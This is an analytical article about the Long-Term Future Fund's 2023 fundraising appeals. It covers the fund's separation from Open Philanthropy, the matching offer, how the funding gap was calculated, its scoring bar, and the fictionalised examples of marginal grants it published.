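# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 funding appeals and its accounts of marginal grants

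## The fund, its sources of money and the posts of 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a donor-supported fund that made small grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from artificial intelligence (AI). It was one of four funds at EA Funds, an organisation started in 2017 for donors in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. LTFF's managers decided in 2026 to close the fund. In August 2023 they told donors on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that LTFF was short of money. Over the next few weeks they published an unusually open account of its finances, standards and failings.

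### Open applications and part-time managers

Anyone could apply to LTFF at any time, for almost any project that might improve the long-term future. The fund specialised in individuals, small projects and new organisations. Linch Zhang, one of the fund's managers, and Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, put the average grant at $34,600 in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). The grants listed in the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) included $23,544 for twelve episodes of a podcast in which AI safety researchers explain their work, and $100,000 towards two years of one researcher's stipend. LTFF also gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs mentors with newcomers to AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

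Fund managers evaluated the applications and approved those whose average score was high enough. Asya Bergal, who had chaired LTFF since February 2021, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that managers generally worked three to ten hours a week. Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds. Most managers had other jobs in the field. Oliver Habryka, for example, ran the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, and Lauro Langosco was a doctoral student in AI safety at Cambridge. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Zhang and Parikh (2023) presented these outside jobs as a strength. They argued that grantmakers rarely learn whether a decision was right, and that people who spend their days working on the problems themselves stay in closer touch with reality.

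The arrangement dated from when the fund was much smaller. When Bergal joined in June 2020, LTFF had five managers and ran three application rounds a year. It received 211 applications in 2020 and funded 34 of them, for about $1.3M. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1M. Applications had grown about fourfold and grants almost eightfold, while the average grant had, if anything, shrunk a little. Because the fund grew by dealing with many more people, it needed more of its managers' time as well as more of donors' money. Bergal thought the switch to rolling applications, the biggest change she had pushed for, had brought in good projects that other funders never saw.

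### FTX and the fall in donations

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, shut down. The Future Fund had been a large new source of money for the kinds of project that LTFF supported. Bergal said that more people then applied to her own fund, LTFF, and that each decision became harder and carried higher stakes because there was less money elsewhere.

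But demand was already rising before FTX's collapse. Bergal and colleagues counted an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Even if November and December 2022 had each brought 100 applications, the first ten months of that year would have averaged about 63. FTX's collapse can explain some of the later rise, but most of the first doubling must have had another cause, plausibly the always-open application form.

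Donations, however, fell. Zhang and Parikh blamed much of the decline on FTX, partly because its failure left other longtermist organisations (those working for the long-term future) with funding gaps too. They also guessed that weak technology share and cryptocurrency prices had left the fund's usual donors with less to give. In *EA Funds organisational update*, Parikh (2023) gave another reason, which was that he had spent relatively little time looking after donors. In a reply under that post, he estimated that EA Funds spent roughly a hundred times as long evaluating grants as raising money. Nobody tried to measure how much each cause contributed. This mattered to donors because a market recovery might bring old supporters back without any help from the fund, but the fund would have to act to correct its neglect of donors.

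LTFF was already spending more than it raised in 2022. Zhang and Parikh reported $7.4M in donations and $12M in payments for that year. Zhang elsewhere put the year's grants at about $10M, but on either figure the fund must have drawn on money from earlier years.

### The separation from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in this area (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), supplied about $3M of LTFF's $7.4M in 2022, or 40%, according to Zhang and Parikh. The share is roughly 45% in the payout report. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), a sister fund that supports effective altruism community projects, received 84% of its money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also covered the whole operating budget of EA Funds.

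The two organisations also shared people. Bergal joined Open Philanthropy two months after becoming chair of LTFF, and Max Daniel, the chair of EAIF, joined in November 2022. Both worked there under Claire Zabel, a senior program officer. Zabel also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds, and in that role she met Parikh regularly to hear updates and give advice. As mitigating factors, Parikh noted that most of LTFF's money came from other donors, that Open Philanthropy as an organisation saw little of the funds' activities, and that its grants came with few conditions.

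On 2 August 2023 he announced that the organisations would become more separate. Daniel stepped down as chair of EAIF that day, and Bergal planned to step down as chair of LTFF in October. Parikh would meet with another board member instead of Zabel. Open Philanthropy would stop giving fixed grants and instead give $2 for each $1 that others donated, up to $3.5M per fund over six months.

Open Philanthropy's staff had made the first approach earlier that year, but Parikh had his own reasons to welcome it. He wanted small projects to rely less on a single funder and people to feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. He also wanted room to back work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. His best evidence of a problem was that some managers at the funds believed they should give Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight in their decisions than either he or Open Philanthropy's own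 evaluator thought necessary. The match also addressed a worry about ordinary donations. Zhang and Parikh explained that under the old system, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less, so the donor in effect paid for Open Philanthropy's other projects.

Zabel wrote a section of the announcement. She wanted the funds to depend less on Open Philanthropy's view of them, and she saw independent grantmakers as a guard against its blind spots. But she also wanted to save money for the projects that seemed best to her organisation, and she cautioned readers against taking the match as a strong endorsement. By late August, Zhang and Parikh were also mentioning that Open Philanthropy wanted to limit the risk to its reputation from its entanglement with the funds.

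Michael St Jules, commenting on the late-August appeal, suggested that the match might be a parting grant to an organisation that no longer met Open Philanthropy's standard, like the last large grant it made when it spun off its criminal justice work. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its standard for longtermist grants, and about half of its earlier ones would no longer have passed. Parikh had argued in the same exchange that past grants and the offer of a match were some evidence that Open Philanthropy valued the funds above its alternatives. Zabel's wording fits either view, and she did not promise to continue after six months. The separation was incomplete, since the new rule applied only to chairs and, as LTFF guest manager Daniel Eth pointed out, an Open Philanthropy employee could still serve as an ordinary fund manager. Open Philanthropy (2025) later recommended a further $602,000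 for EA Funds' operating expenses.

### Bergal's reflections and the shortage of staff time

Bergal published her reflections four minutes after Parikh's announcement. She still thought LTFF had done good overall, but most of her post was about what had gone wrong, starting with slow replies. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for a reply. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, a figure she called very unstable; a small number of applicants had waited a very long time.

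Bergal thought the trouble lay in the fund's structure. People with other jobs and no line manager found it hard to work reliable hours, and rolling applications had replaced three predictable busy periods with a constant stream of separate deadlines. By default, only one manager looked at most applications before Bergal gave them a second look, so decisions had to wait for her. She accepted a fair share of the blame. Managers had also stopped discussing grants with one another, and the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

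Habryka gave figures for LTFF's staff shortage in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023). LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. He guessed that Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team made 350 to 450 with seven or eight full-time people. That is roughly 170 grants per full-time worker at LTFF and 45 to 65 at Open Philanthropy, whose grants were far larger. Zhang thought some of the dysfunction arose because Bergal, the chair, was unsure whether her hours did more good at LTFF or in her main job.

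The delays hurt applicants. JJ Hepburn wrote under Parikh's announcement that his experience with EA Funds was a significant part of his decision to shut down his organisation, AI Safety Support. In the Long-Term Future Fund's question thread, Ryan Carey observed that the website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and he suggested that people who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy might have to look elsewhere. Zhang called this very fair. Parikh disagreed, saying that other funders in the area were not clearly faster, and Abraham Rowe, who had raised money for nonprofits, guessed that two months was faster than about 80% of institutional funders. Habryka thought it unfair to judge the fund after a roughly fivefold rise in volume. A commenter named Rebecca replied that the growth had lasted between eight months and two years, which was long enough for a fund to adapt. Her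 point is hard to answer because applications had begun to climb well before FTX failed. The comparison with other funders is a better defence, but it does not excuse the wrong information on the website.

Bergal was less apologetic about transparency. She had stopped requiring detailed payout reports and had let grantees keep their grants out of the public record. Such grants received 11% of the money that LTFF recommended between January 2022 and April 2023. Bergal argued that the fund could do good by adding to the community's shared knowledge or by making more good grants, and she had always believed more in making grants. She therefore thought that managers overwhelmed with applications should spend their time evaluating them. She conceded that people could reasonably disagree, and that managers were never likely to write reports voluntarily unless she actively encouraged them. The argument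 is stronger for a fund with an assured income than for one that must persuade strangers to give, and Bergal expected more reports as LTFF did more of its own fundraising.

Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, made the sharpest criticism of how the fund chose its grantees in a comment on Bergal's post. She wrote that managers had little time and a fair amount of power, so they relied on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant. In her account, LTFF found it easy to fund effective altruists and members of the related rationalist community, but was much less likely to spot promising strangers. The shortage of time also led it to favour individuals over ambitious new organisations, which take longer to assess. Kagan had left because of other duties after FTX collapsed. She did not return because she had grown sceptical of a system that moved money "primarily within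 existing social circles" with little supervision.

Kagan offered no figures, but she had seen the decisions from inside, and her account casts some doubt on a claim that Zhang and Parikh made to donors later that month. They wrote that the open form let LTFF rely on formal channels instead of informal networks. An open form widens the pool of applicants, but a hurried evaluator can still prefer the names he or she knows.

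Kagan proposed hiring people with more time and less expertise. Bergal had tried something similar and found that weaker evaluators added to her workload, because she could not trust their summaries and felt compelled to read the full applications herself. Joel Becker, another commenter, suggested a compromise in which junior staff would rate each grant's potential for harm and pass only the riskier ones upwards. Bergal admitted that she did not know how much quality the fund would lose by moving faster, but thought there might well be a better arrangement than the existing one.

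### The posts in order

Zhang and Parikh wrote the marginal-grant post, with considerable help from Eth. Bergal contributed the reflections to the August posts and was also the lead author of the payout report. The marginal-grant post dates from 10 August at the latest, because a forum comment from that day links to it, and the LessWrong copy went up on 11 August. Later that month, Zhang (2023) warned in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that other grantmakers sometimes have a good reason for not funding a fairly well-known project. He opened the question thread on 30 August with "September 2023" in its title because he planned to answer in the first week or so of September.

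| Date in 2023 (UTC) | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| By 2 August | Bergal and colleagues | Payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 |
| 2 August, 01:28 | Parikh, with a section by Zabel | Separation from Open Philanthropy and the match |
| 2 August, 01:32 | Bergal | Reflections on chairing LTFF |
| By 10 August | Zhang and Parikh | What a marginal grant looks like |
| 23 August | Zhang | Adverse selection in grantmaking |
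| 29 August | Zhang and Parikh | Joint appeal for LTFF and EAIF |
| 30 August | Zhang, with answers from other managers | Questions and answers |

A companion piece about marginal grants at EAIF followed on 12 October, and another on 15 November listed hypothetical grants that LTFF had narrowly rejected.

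## How the funding gap was calculated, and the case for giving at once

In a post on 2 August, Parikh sought $1.27M for LTFF beyond what he expected it to receive over the next six months. In another on 29 August, Zhang and Parikh sought about $2M. Both sums started from a funding gap, the difference between what the managers thought the fund should spend in a period and what they expected it to receive. If donors did not fill the gap, the managers would have to turn down applications they wanted to approve.

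### Where the $1M a month came from

The managers thought LTFF should spend $1M a month. According to Bergal and colleagues, the fund had spent about that much on average in March, April and May 2023 to keep its funding bar steady. The bar is the lowest average score at which managers approve an application, and Bergal estimated it from funding gaps and available money across the whole longtermist field after November 2022. Parikh was confident he could find enough projects above the bar to use the money.

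The gap was therefore only as reliable as her judgement. A higher bar would have shrunk it without any change in the fund's income. EAIF's figure of $800k a month was even less reliable. Zhang and Parikh based it on the share of past spending that they believed would meet Open Philanthropy's standard. Open Philanthropy had advised them briefly, but they had not checked that it agreed with their estimate.

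The $1M a month figure for LTFF was also at the high end of the available figures. The fund's grants had averaged about $760k a month in the year to March 2023. Bergal and colleagues hoped to raise at least $10M for the coming year, and the marginal-grant post gave a target of about $5M for six months. Both targets equal roughly $830k a month.

Reserves may explain part of the difference. LTFF held $992,870.53 on 3 July, so $5M of new money plus the reserve would have covered six months at $1M a month. But neither August calculation subtracted the reserve. Subtracting it would have cut the later request for extra donations from about $2M to about $1M. A fund needs some cash in hand, and LTFF may already have promised part of this money to grantees, but donors could reasonably have expected the calculation to include it. The estimate of need also changed a lot over time. *A Qualitative Case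 for LTFF* (2024) gave it as "likely well over $1M annually", which is a loose minimum but far below $12M a year.

### The two calculations

| Over six months | 2 August | 29 August |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal spending | $6M | $6.2M |
| Donations expected without an appeal | $720k | $700k |
| The same with the match | $2.16M | $2.1M |
| Shortfall | $3.84M | $4.1M |
| Extra donations sought | $1.27M | about $2M |
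| Total donations needed | $1.99M | $2.7M |

In the first calculation, Parikh expected donations of $120k a month. The match would triple this to $360k, leaving $640k a month unfunded. He divided this by three, because the match would also add two dollars to each new dollar donated, and got $213k a month in extra donations.

He overlooked the $3.5M limit on the match, which the first $1.75M of donations would have used up. The $1.99M in donations implied by Parikh's calculation would have needed $3.98M in matching money. With the limit applied, LTFF would have ended up with about $5.5M, half a million dollars short of the target.

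Zhang and Parikh corrected this in the later appeal. The expected $700k and the next $1.05M of donations would use up the match, and donors would have to supply the last $950k or so without matching. The $2.7M from donors and $3.5M from Open Philanthropy add up to $6.2M. About $500k of the increase in the request came from the match limit, and nearly all the rest from $200k of operating costs. EAIF's request rose only from $1.2M to $1.3M between the two posts, because its total stayed just under the limit.

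The operating costs were new. When a commenter asked on 2 August who would take over paying them from Open Philanthropy, Parikh was not sure. Zhang estimated that running EA Funds would probably cost about $800k a year and suggested that LTFF and EAIF donors each pay half. Historically, 60–80% of this budget had gone to the parent charity's operations team for payments, legal work and technology. Most of the rest paid for Parikh's salary, contractors and grantmakers' time at $60 an hour, although many grantmakers volunteered. EA Funds had not yet decided to make the change, which would have reduced the share of a donation that reached grantees from 100% to about 94–97%. Zhang thought extra operating money was quite valuable, but disclosed that his own hours at EA Funds partly depended on it.

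### What the match did to a donor's choice

The match depended on LTFF and EAIF continuing to work broadly as before. Open Philanthropy would not match money from a funder who gave the two funds more than $5M a year in total, or who seemed to give more than $20M a year to the wider field. Zabel worried that including such funders would make the two funds more dependent on the existing major donors. Parikh warned that any later match might be at a lower rate.

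Whether the 2:1 match effectively tripled a gift depended on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the $2 it added to each $1. In her section of Parikh's announcement, Zabel wrote that the money would probably have gone to other grants in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio.

Let L be the good done by a dollar at LTFF, O the good done by a dollar in Open Philanthropy's other grants, and A the good done by a dollar at the donor's best alternative. A matched donation of $1 puts $3 into LTFF and takes $2 away from Open Philanthropy's other grants, so it is worth 3L − 2O. Giving to LTFF does more good than the alternative if 3L − 2O is greater than A.

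| Value of Open Philanthropy's other grants (O) | Value of donating $1 to LTFF (3L − 2O) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3L |
| 0.1L | 2.8L |
| 0.9L | 1.2L |
| L | L |
| 1.5L | 0 |

Zhang gave the cases of 0.1L and 0.9L in a comment. The formula also explains the advice in the marginal-grant post to give elsewhere if another organisation was better than LTFF by a factor of "between 1x and 3x", depending on the donor's view of Open Philanthropy's money. A donor who thinks Open Philanthropy's other grants are worthless should prefer LTFF unless the alternative is more than three times as good. For a donor who thinks they are as good as LTFF's, the multiplier is one. The advice didn't cover donors who rate Open Philanthropy's grants above LTFF's, for whom the multiplier is below one. If O is more than 1.5L, a matched gift does harm on balance.

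The managers' statements suggest a multiplier in the lower part of the range. Zhang and Parikh guessed that LTFF and EAIF had made grants of similar expected quality to Open Philanthropy's in AI safety and community building, though they called this "a pretty loose statement". Taken literally, their guess implies a multiplier near one. In the question thread, Zhang guessed that LTFF's marginal grants (the ones it would make only with slightly more money) were at least as good as those of any other large longtermist funder. LTFF's shortage of money supports his guess, because the grants it was giving up were better than usual. But Open Philanthropy's higher standard would also increase O.

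The formula also assumes that each dollar donated brings in $2 that LTFF would not otherwise get. That was untrue of the last $950k in the August request, which had no match. It was also untrue if other donors were going to use up the match before the deadline, since an early gift would then draw matching money that a later gift would have drawn. Zhang announced on 21 December that donors had filled LTFF's match. An extra dollar given in September therefore probably made Open Philanthropy's money arrive sooner but added only about one dollar to the six-month total.

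Zhang also considered two funders who each think their own grants are ten times as good as the other's. If they know each other well and cooperate elsewhere, he argued, they should be able to find a better arrangement than each trying to capture the other's money. A donor who treats the match purely as a way to move funds out of Open Philanthropy's portfolio ignores this possibility.

### The case for giving at once

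In the late-August appeal, Habryka argued most strongly for giving at once. He thought the next $1.3M for LTFF, or about $430k before matching, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. He preferred donations now to donations in December because he expected larger funders to step in by then and many good applications could not wait. But he had reservations about LTFF and its future, had not been fundraising publicly for it, and was unsure about the value of anything beyond about $2M, which was less than a third of the $6.2M budget. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had just assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund a third to a half of them and thought LTFF could use another $2M to $3M.

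Many of the pressing applications came from SERI MATS participants who wanted to continue research they had begun on the programme. The programme's calendar supports Habryka's point. A four-month extension began on 18 September, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Drew, Gil and colleagues, 2023). MATS accepted 25 of the 33 applicants to the extension, mainly on the basis of their mentors' endorsements, the marks for their research plans, and whether they had secured outside funding, typically from LTFF or Open Philanthropy. A late answer from LTFF could therefore weaken a researcher's application to the extension as well as leave them without income.

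Some of these people might have found money elsewhere. Bergal thought Open Philanthropy might fund some of the MATS participants. But she estimated that only about 10% of LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes, and Open Philanthropy had no open application for direct AI safety research at the time.

Waiting also hurt other applicants. LTFF had put on hold about 40% of the grants above its bar, those with the lowest scores, until it knew how much money it would have. One applicant commented under the payout report that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice in four months and heard nothing. In the question thread, Zhang acknowledged that holding grants and looking for other funders probably made the fund's delays worse.

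Aaron Bergman, a commenter, asked roughly how much more a dollar was worth now than later. Parikh guessed that $100 now was as useful to the funds as $140 in three months, or $350 in six months, when the match would have ended. He described these numbers as mostly a gut impression. With the match, $100 in August brought in $300 and $140 in November would bring in $420, whereas $350 in February would bring in $350. Parikh's figures thus made each dollar the funds received less valuable in November than in February, and he did not explain why.

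Another commenter, TylerMaule, found the three-month figure implausible. A premium of 40% every three months is 160% a year, or about 280% if it compounds. If the fund's need was that great, he argued, someone would already have taken out a loan or brought regular donations forward. He asked whether any grantee would prefer $10,000 now to $14,000 in three months. Daniel Eth replied that this was the wrong comparison, because more money would pay for additional grants rather than enlarge existing ones. The claim was that the grants LTFF could not fund now were 40% better per dollar than those it would be unable to fund in a few months.

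Maule then suggested paying in instalments. Many of the example grants were stipends for six to twelve months, so LTFF could pay half now and the rest when the large donors arrived. LTFF's side replied that independent researchers already found a twelve-month grant precarious. With three months' funding, they would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and some would leave for universities or companies. Project leaders would struggle to hire anyone, and it might be impossible to fund a graduate student for part of a term. Maule accepted that paying in full upfront was better, but as a donor he would still rather support 14 researchers in instalments than 10 of similar quality paid in advance. LTFF's side gave good reasons to expect some loss from instalments, but no reason to think the loss would be as large as 40%.

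He also proposed that LTFF borrow $300k, which seemed reasonable to him if it expected to take in $3M to $6M by the end of the year. He offered to give to LTFF straight away if it would send 120% of the sum to EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund in December. Zhang welcomed the offer and said he might return to it later in September if money was still very tight and nobody had made a cheaper one. But Zhang saw a problem with borrowing against a forecast. If donors really were going to give millions by December, the public appeal should soon bring in some donations or firm promises. If it didn't, he would have to lower the forecast.

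Zhang was not sure he agreed with Parikh's numbers. If the fund had waited until November to make an ordinary year-end appeal, he would have preferred $10,000 immediately to $20,000 in December, a steeper premium than Parikh's. But the August appeal had encouraged people to give early, and he found the resulting calculation confusing. In practice he was comparing $100,000 that LTFF knew about with $140,000 that a donor was privately thinking of giving later. Maule pointed out that this was a very different question from the one Parikh had answered, and said he understood the preference for real money. This distinction removed much of their disagreement. A donor with a good reason to wait, such as a tax advantage in January, could make a firm promise, and LTFF could plan around it or even borrow against it.

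The case for urgency and the calculation of the gap also rest on different assumptions about December. Parikh calculated the $4.1M shortfall by assuming that donations would stay at their recent low level for all six months, without the usual December rise, but he and Zhang relied on a large December rise to argue that money given in August was especially valuable. Zhang expected a normal year-end appeal to raise $1M to $2M, at least half of the extra donations they were seeking. The two positions are compatible, because Parikh was forecasting donations without any appeal. But they suggest that much of the money might have come without the August appeal, and that the appeal mattered most for applicants who needed an answer in the autumn.

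Zhang noted that if donations instead stayed near $100k a month permanently, there would be less reason to hurry, since money would be just as scarce later. In that case, he thought LTFF would have to consider shrinking or closing. He also wanted money early because it would be hard to recruit a successor to Bergal as chair without a good prospect of enough money to make the job worthwhile.

### The managers' reasons not to donate

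Zhang and Parikh listed reasons for giving elsewhere. They had much less control over grantees than the head of an organisation has over staff, so they were less able to stop a grantee from publishing dangerous information or damaging the field's reputation. Donors who pooled their money in LTFF also left more decisions to a single grantmaker. Small grants supported a culture of grant-seeking among talented people who might do more good in a technology company, a university or a policy job. The managers considered these problems structural and did not expect to solve them.

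They were more hopeful about fixing their slow replies and lack of feedback to applicants. They also did little to seek out promising projects, and the fund had no technical expert in biosecurity, although pandemics were one of its main concerns.

A LessWrong user called sapphire raised a more basic objection, which Zhang copied to the EA Forum. Sapphire would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if not for a worry that AI safety work was helping to advance AI capabilities. Zhang replied on LessWrong that he doubted anyone could be much more than 60% or 70% confident that a longtermist project would be beneficial. The formula for the match assumes that L is positive, so a donor who shared sapphire's worry would have had no reason to give at any matching rate.

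## The funding bar and what a marginal grant looked like

How much good an extra dollar did at LTFF depended on which application it paid for. In the August 2023 post on marginal grants, Zhang and Parikh explained how the fund chose between applications and which others it would fund if donors gave more.

### How an application got its score

Each application went to one manager, called its principal investigator, who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, then scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the application if the average score was above the bar.

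When a commenter asked what a score of zero meant, one manager replied that in principle it meant the grant was no better than burning the money, and that a negative score meant the project would do harm even if it cost nothing. In practice, managers differed in how they scored projects that seemed slightly harmful. The manager who replied usually gave them a low positive score, so that more confident colleagues could win the vote. Another gave them a negative score but offered to change or delete it if others felt strongly. This difference could decide whether a project passed. Suppose two managers give a project 4 and a third thinks it slightly harmful. A 1 from the third manager would make the average 3.0, above the August bar of 2.9, while a −1 would make it 2.3, below the bar.

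Averaging also means that one manager's high score can get a grant funded. Scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3.0, while three scores of 2.8 fall short. In the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) described a general policy of leaning towards a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. They thought individual excitement was better than consensus at finding the rare big success. One grant that divided the managers was $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for people interested in AI safety. The fund's principal investigator for the grant strongly supported it, and it passed on a vote although two managers who examined it in detail doubted that it met the bar.

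Most applications got less attention than that. Usually only one manager and the chair looked at them, so the "average" was often close to a single person's opinion.

### Why the bar rose

LTFF's bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August. Zhang explained in the question thread that managers tried to keep the bar level with Open Philanthropy's in 2021 and 2022. They raised it to 2.5, Bergal's estimate, because the whole longtermist field had less money. They raised it to 2.9 because LTFF itself was short of cash. Zhang thought this had pushed the fund's bar out of line with Open Philanthropy's after June, and he hoped to realign them by about October.

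After November 2022, the managers thought the field had better uses for its money than projects scoring between 2.0 and 2.5. They still wanted to fund projects scoring between 2.5 and 2.9, and in August they were holding these back or referring them to other funders only because LTFF lacked the money. A new donation could therefore fund projects in this higher range.

The bar followed donations so closely because LTFF saved very little, evening out its spending over a few months but not over years. After a windfall, it would look for more applications and lower the bar. Zhang and Parikh argued that they were not experts on when longtermist money would do the most good, and that donors could invest spare cash more aggressively than a charity could. The donor community had also objected to funds that held on to their money. LTFF's policy left the timing to donors, but it made an applicant's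 chances depend on the month, so a project with a score of 2.6 would have passed in June but failed in August.

### From a ranking to fictional grants

Zhang and Parikh wanted donors to think about the marginal grant instead of assuming, as they sometimes do, that their money pays for a charity's average or even best work. A fund that pays for its highest-scoring applications first would make its best grants, and most of its ordinary ones, without the extra donation, so the donation pays for a grant close to the bar.

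Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by average score. He added up their costs from the top of the list to see how far different budgets would reach, and used those cutoffs to divide the list into groups. He and Zhang then drew applications at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictionalised grants to protect the applicants' identities.

| Budget for six months | Bar | Examples of what the budget would add |
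|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | $40,000 for a four-month fellowship for a vital senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution; $4,000 for an expert to spend three weeks with a biosecurity team |
| $1M | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting AI models; $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety |
| $5M | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations; $15,000 to translate a blog series on AI and the future into Spanish |
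| $7.5M | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD graduate whose earlier grant had produced little; $58,000 for a firm to teach communication skills to staff at longtermist organisations |
| $10M | Below 2.0 | $75,000 for a master's degree in conflict and security; $2,000 for a student to present a paper that managers did not think especially useful |

The smallest and largest budgets were partly hypothetical. Zhang and Parikh expected that with only $100,000, many managers would quit and the rest would spend their time referring applicants elsewhere. Some managers and advisers would also have refused to fund any biosecurity project with that budget. Before November 2022, LTFF had never spent $7.5M in six months, because it had not received enough applications above the old bar. With $10M, the managers might have started projects of their own or reconsidered saving money. They would not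 fund a project they expected to do net harm, however much money they had.

Zhang and Parikh worked through what LTFF would fund with $1.2M. The first $1M would probably pay for everything in the top two groups, and the remaining $200,000 would go to projects in the $5M group. That group contains about $4M of projects, so $200,000 would cover only the best-scoring 5% of it by cost. But the examples were drawn at random from the whole group, so they better represent what LTFF would fund with about $3M. The projects a donor would add at $1.2M should be somewhat better.

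LTFF's reserves and firm promises already came to roughly $1M, enough to pay for the most impressive projects in the table without new donors. The main question in August was therefore whether the $5M group was worth supporting. By 13 September, in an update to the joint appeal, Zhang estimated that the fund had enough for about half of that group.

### Zhang's borderline applicant

Zhang also described a common kind of borderline applicant, who is finishing or has just finished a degree at an Ivy League or similar university and wants a stipend for independent research. A fairly prominent researcher may be mentoring the applicant and be excited about the project, while LTFF's managers and some of its advisers are not. Other applicants of this type want to take an introductory AI safety course, or to read and think until they can decide which global risks matter most. They have usually joined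 a local effective altruism group or a reading group, and their ability seems above average but not exceptional.

Zhang would view the applicant more favourably if they had a stronger research record or showed signs of unusual talent. Dishonesty, a tendency to take risky actions without consulting others, or rumours too minor for the movement's community health team to investigate would count against them.

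He thought the median application of this kind would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5, so this student would have had a fair chance of a grant in October 2022 but would probably have been rejected in early 2023. Zhang presented the portrait as showing applications near the current bar, but the bar had since risen to 2.9, and Eth confirmed in the question thread that such a grant was by then well below it. Donors who took the portrait as a description of what their money would buy in August would have undervalued LTFF. Eth expected most of the benefit of funding such people to come from the chance that one of them would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, rather than from the first project.

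### How far to trust the examples

Zhang and Parikh acknowledged that managers scored carefully only near the bar. The managers were trying to judge whether an application would pass, not how much good it would do per dollar. The bar was 2.5 for most of the six months that Parikh ranked, so his ranking should be most reliable near the bottom of the $5M group. The order of projects far above that level may depend a good deal on chance. This matters little for the advice to donors, who were not being asked to fund the top groups.

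A more serious weakness is that the examples contain little about the applicants. LTFF's decisions depended heavily on the person and on how well the project suited them, so Zhang and Parikh discouraged people from copying projects in the higher groups. A real grant shows how misleading a short description can be. Two of the four examples in the lowest group were master's degrees, yet LTFF gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards a master's in computer science at Stanford from September 2023, at about the time the bar peaked. According to Zhang and colleagues, some managers doubted his proposed research and were unsure about funding master's degrees in general. But he had started and led Stanford's AI alignment group, and they thought he was better at setting his own direction than the median MATS graduate.

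A commenter pointed out that the random draw should have given larger grants a proportionally larger chance of selection, because donors should care about the good done per dollar. Instead, every application in a group had the same chance. LTFF's grants ranged from $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th. In a group with one grant of $169,000 and 84 of $2,000, the large grant is about half the money, but a simple draw would pick it only once in 85 tries. Similarly, nine of the 19 published examples with a fixed price cost $15,000 or less, and together those nine account for only 11% of the total cost. LTFF's side accepted the criticism in its reply. A donor can partly correct for the imbalance by paying more attention to the expensive examples.

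### Private reasons for a refusal

The examples omit some information because LTFF could not publish it. Zhang's August post on adverse selection dealt with such cases. A new donor who sees only an appealing proposal may be choosing among proposals that other grantmakers have already turned down for reasons they kept private.

Zhang's anonymised cases, most from his own work at LTFF, show how this happens. An academic proposed what seemed to be a new line of safety research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was a common one. Another applicant sounded clever and had a promising plan, but had produced nothing with an earlier LTFF grant and had not explained why. Zhang followed up rumours about a third applicant and found integrity problems that made him unwilling to recommend the grant. Several donors told one of his colleagues that they had funded projects because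 they were confident LTFF would also fund them, but more slowly. LTFF had already rejected some of those projects.

Zhang did not claim that refusals were always right. He described looking into minor concerns about one applicant, then learning that another funder had already paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. As far as he could tell, none of his concerns came true. He also said that most rejected projects did not seem worth their cost.

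A commenter from Manifund, another small funder, preferred to think like an early investor in start-ups, for whom missing one huge success is worse than backing many failures. If one project out of 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, funding them all yields a net gain of 600, so careful screening may not be worth the successes it loses. The commenter conceded that screening would matter a lot if two projects did 1,000 units of good and three did 1,000 units of harm. Another commenter objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant in this field can do wider damage.

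Zhang's warning is a reason to give through a fund that can make private enquiries, but it also means donors have to take more on trust. In the question thread, a commenter, Mckiev, asked for a public list of the real applications that LTFF would fund if it had the money, with their scores. Parikh offered a fictional example instead. Mckiev wanted real projects so that donors could support them directly, with LTFF's endorsement as a strong signal of quality. But a public list would have exposed applicants and shown other funders which projects LTFF had passed over.

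### The lists of near misses

By November 2023 Parikh had a better idea of how much LTFF could spend each month and who was applying, so he no longer needed five budgets. With Zhang's help he published *Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected* (2023), which contained ten fictionalised cases, each based on one to three applications from the previous three months or so. In one, a former academic asked for $25,000 to study how Australia could cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. In another, a software engineer with seven years' experience asked for $50,000 to move into AI safety. A third applicant, a British policy researcher, wanted $10,000, mainly for an immigration lawyer, because most national security jobs in the US government require a green card.

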